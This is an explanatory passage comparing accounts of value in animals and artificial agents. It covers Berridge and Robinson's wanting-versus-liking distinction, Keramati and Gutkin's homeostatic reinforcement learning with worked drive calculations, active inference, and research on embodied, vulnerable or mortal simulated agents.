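Robinson and Berridge measured *wanting* and *liking* separately, though everyday talk about value often treats them as the same thing. Wanting is the pull that a reward or its cue exerts on behaviour, which they measured by how much rats approached, sniffed and nibbled a lever. Liking is the pleasure of the reward itself. Researchers can measure it by counting rats' movements, because rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they taste something pleasant, and gape when they taste something disgusting.

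The salt experiment shows that need can change both wanting and liking, but it doesn't separate them. When the salt-deprived rats tasted the salt water, they showed about 40 times as many signs of liking as before. The lever alone had already produced some of these signs in more than 80 per cent of the rats.

The main argument for separating them concerns dopamine. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, reviewed earlier work and tested what remained of reward after dopamine loss. They concluded that dopamine carries wanting, but not the pleasure of a reward or learning about it. Their claim about learning conflicts with the evidence that dopamine carries prediction errors. Their claim about wanting also has exceptions. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not affect rats'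 appetite for salt, though it did affect how much water they drank.

If an animal can want something without liking it, its choices can depart from how good it finds the results. Robinson and Berridge suggest that people with an addiction may want a drug even when they know taking it will be unpleasant. A Q-learning system with enough practice has no counterpart to this, because it lowers the value of an action that keeps bringing less reward than expected. "Value" in an animal may therefore refer to two signals, wanting and liking, whereas a Q-learning system has a forecast of future reward and the reward itself.

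### Reward as a smaller distance from a set point

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, offer a definition of reward that starts from the body. Each quantity that the body regulates, such as temperature or blood sugar, has an ideal level called its *set point*. *Drive* is the distance between the body's present state and its set points. With two needs, and ordinary straight-line distance, it is

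D = √((f* − f)² + (w* − w)²)

where f and w are the body's levels of food and water, and f* and w* are their set points. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose a meal supplies 3 units of food and a drink supplies 4 units of water.

| Body beforehand | Drive | Reward for the meal | Reward for the drink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 short of food, 4 short of water | 5 | 1 | 2 |
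| 3 short of food, enough water | 3 | 3 | −2 |
| Enough food, 4 short of water | 4 | −1 | 4 |

The same meal is worth 1, 3 or −1, depending on the state of the animal's body. It is worth less to an animal that is both hungry and thirsty than to one that is only hungry, because thirst accounts for much of the distance between the thirsty animal's current state and its ideal state. Keramati and Gutkin allow other formulas for this distance, and show that with suitable settings the rewards also make an animal averse to risk.

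In the first row, eating and then drinking brings 1 + 4 = 5, and drinking and then eating brings 2 + 3 = 5. The order matters only if later rewards count for less. With a discount rate of 0.9, drinking first brings 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7 and eating first brings 4.6. This is an instance of a general result. Over an unlimited future, the total discounted reward is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the drive at the start, D₁ the drive after one step, and so on. Since D₀ is fixed, a system that collects as much reward as possible also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points, with nearer times counting for more. Without discounting, the total is simply the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. An animal could then nearly starve on the way without losing any reward, provided it ate enough later.

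The theory also covers preparation for a need that hasn't arisen yet. Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature, but if a signal comes before each injection, the drop shrinks over about eight days. When researchers gave the signal without the alcohol on the ninth day, the rats' temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same response, because warming up in advance kept its temperature closer to the set point overall.

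Even when a system's rewards depend on need, its choices may not reflect its current need. A Q-learning system with these rewards still stores forecasts. If it had encountered the salt lever only when its body had plenty of salt, it would avoid the lever in its first salt shortage, even though salt would now bring a positive reward. The system also has to predict what each outcome will do to its body. Yoshida and colleagues describe an intermediate design in which the agent knows how its internal state changes but has to learn about the outside world.

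Homeostatic reinforcement learning is a version of the common-scale view, since the distance puts food and water on one scale. Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, object to merging needs. An animal in a burning building could lower the sum of its needs by escaping the heat and still suffocate. Straight-line distance reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If a 9-unit shortage of oxygen is fatal, a body with that shortage and no other needs has a drive of 9, while a body in a survivable state with two needs of 7 has a higher drive of 9.9.

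Solms and colleagues concede in a footnote that an agent must finally compare its plans by a single quantity, but they want the agent to calculate that quantity from a model that keeps its needs distinct. Yoshida and colleagues describe another option, in which each need has its own learner and the learners compete over the next action. In simulations by Dulberg and colleagues, separate learners did better than a single learner in complex environments.

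### Preferred states instead of reward

*Active inference* is a theory on which an agent acts to make its sensations match what it expects. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009) uses the theory to replace reward with a probability distribution over the states the agent should occupy. A fish "expects" to be in water in the sense that fish are nearly always there.

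A state's *surprise* measures how improbable it is and equals −ln p, where p is the state's probability. If an animal's body is at 37 °C with probability 0.9 and at 33 °C with probability 0.01, the surprise is 0.11 at 37 °C and 4.61 at 33 °C. An agent usually can't calculate the surprise of what it senses, because it doesn't know all the hidden causes of its sensations. It can calculate an upper bound on the surprise, called *free energy*, and reduce that bound by revising its beliefs to fit its sensations and by acting to change its sensations.

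One objection is that an agent that minimizes surprise would sit in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens. Friston and colleagues reply that it would eventually become dehydrated or run low on blood sugar, and both states are very improbable for a living animal.

In a test of the theory, an agent solved a standard problem in which a car has to climb a hill too steep for its engine, so it must first back away to gain speed. The paper concludes that there is no need to invoke reward, value or utility.

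The objection is that this is still value, by a different name. If a designer gives a reinforcement-learning agent a reward of ln p for each state, the rewards at 37 °C and 33 °C are −0.11 and −4.61, and the states keep the same order as before. Keramati and Gutkin make this connection themselves, noting that drive can be read as surprise. Even Friston and Ao (2011) write in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* that agents seek out "the (valuable) states they expect to encounter".

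The objection is right that somebody still has to choose the distribution that sets the agent's preferences. Friston and Ao explain that the agent in the car problem acquired its expectations in an environment that forced it to move in the desired way, so the researchers had already decided what it should prefer.

It is less convincing about how the agent chooses. The car agent reduces the gap between the motion it senses and the motion it expects, much as a thermostat reduces a gap in temperature. It doesn't score several actions and pick the best. An observer could assign values to its states, but these would be only as-if values. Solms and colleagues use a later form of the theory, in which an agent compares whole plans by the free energy it expects from each. This expected free energy is a causal value signal, even if it isn't called one, because it ranks the plans and determines which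 one the agent follows. It differs from ordinary reward in that it also favours plans that reduce the agent's uncertainty.

### Agents with simulated bodies

Researchers have begun to build these ideas into artificial agents. Yoshida and colleagues list homeostatic agents that use camera images and control many joints at once, and one that runs on a physical robot. In one simulation, an agent rewarded only for keeping its internal state stable learned to move its whole body, because it had to travel to reach food. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) describes agents that have vulnerable bodies and can sense a partner's internal state as well as their own.

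Pae (2026), in *Body-Grounded Perspective Formation and Conative Attunement in Artificial Agents*, measured what a simulated body adds to behaviour. The agent moves around a 15-by-15 grid. A number representing its body's health tends to rise near the top and fall near the bottom, and the agent receives only a rough reading of it. Observations are more predictable towards the right. The agent learns to predict how each action would affect its body, and an extra link trains its policy to favour the actions with the best predicted effects.

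Pae trained 30 agents with this link and 30 without it. By the end, agents with the link typically spent 69.0 per cent of their time in the top-right ninth of the grid and 2.2 per cent in the part that was bad for the body. For agents without the link, the figures were 38.4 and 14.6 per cent. Yet both groups accurately predicted the effects on their bodies. The agents without the link resemble the patients who rated a food as less desirable but kept pressing the button for it.

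Pae calls the learning reward-free, but the link gives each action a score for its predicted benefit to the body and trains the policy to prefer high scores. This is very close to training a policy with a critic. The agent also learned its predictions from information an animal never gets, because the simulation calculated what would have happened to the body if the agent had repeated each possible action several times.

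Solms and colleagues are developing an agent that must meet three competing needs to stay "alive" in a simulated world. They argue that such an agent can come to prefer a place where it found something attractive that meets none of its needs, as animals do with places where they received cocaine. Many scientists take this behaviour as a sign of feeling in animals. But the agent is deterministic and its computations are simple, so the behaviour alone can't establish that it feels anything. Solms and colleagues therefore base their case on the agent's structure.

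### Whether only a vulnerable body makes outcomes matter

Solms and colleagues say that language models lack existential stakes. Giving a false answer doesn't threaten a model's survival, whereas their agent moves closer to its own end when it misjudges how to meet its needs.

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea. Damasio co-wrote the paper, which extends his interest in the body from somatic markers to artificial agents. It names two conditions. An agent is *vulnerable* if events in the world can damage its ability to sense, decide or act, and *mortal* if it can enter a state from which it can never recover. Losing a life in a computer game doesn't make an agent mortal, because the program resets and the agent continues. Pae's agents are not mortal by this standard, since each one kept what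 it had learned and started again in the next episode.

Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that an agent under these conditions has to keep itself going, so its own state and actions matter to it without anyone imposing a value on it. They add that such an agent may learn to protect others because its future options often depend on theirs, though they acknowledge that agents can also gain by restricting one another, at least in the short term. They propose a framework for testing these claims but report no experiments.

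Even if the claim is true, it is about whether outcomes matter to a system, which is separate from whether the system can rank them. A chess network ranks moves very well although losing does it no harm. Solms and colleagues' concession about a single quantity supports this distinction, because their agent needs that quantity to choose between plans, as well as having something at stake.

What is at stake for a system can vary independently of how it ranks its options. Suppose two delivery robots run the same program, but a flat battery would permanently erase only one of them. If the program ignores the battery, both robots will choose the same routes until one is erased. If the program treats a flat battery as the worst possible outcome, both will recharge in time. In either case, the robots rank their options the same way because the program contains no information about which of them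 would be erased.

Over generations, mortality can shape how animals rank options. Animals that ignored a shortage of salt or water left fewer descendants, which would explain why what an animal values tends to match what keeps it alive. The reward a designer gives a machine has not been shaped by this kind of selection.
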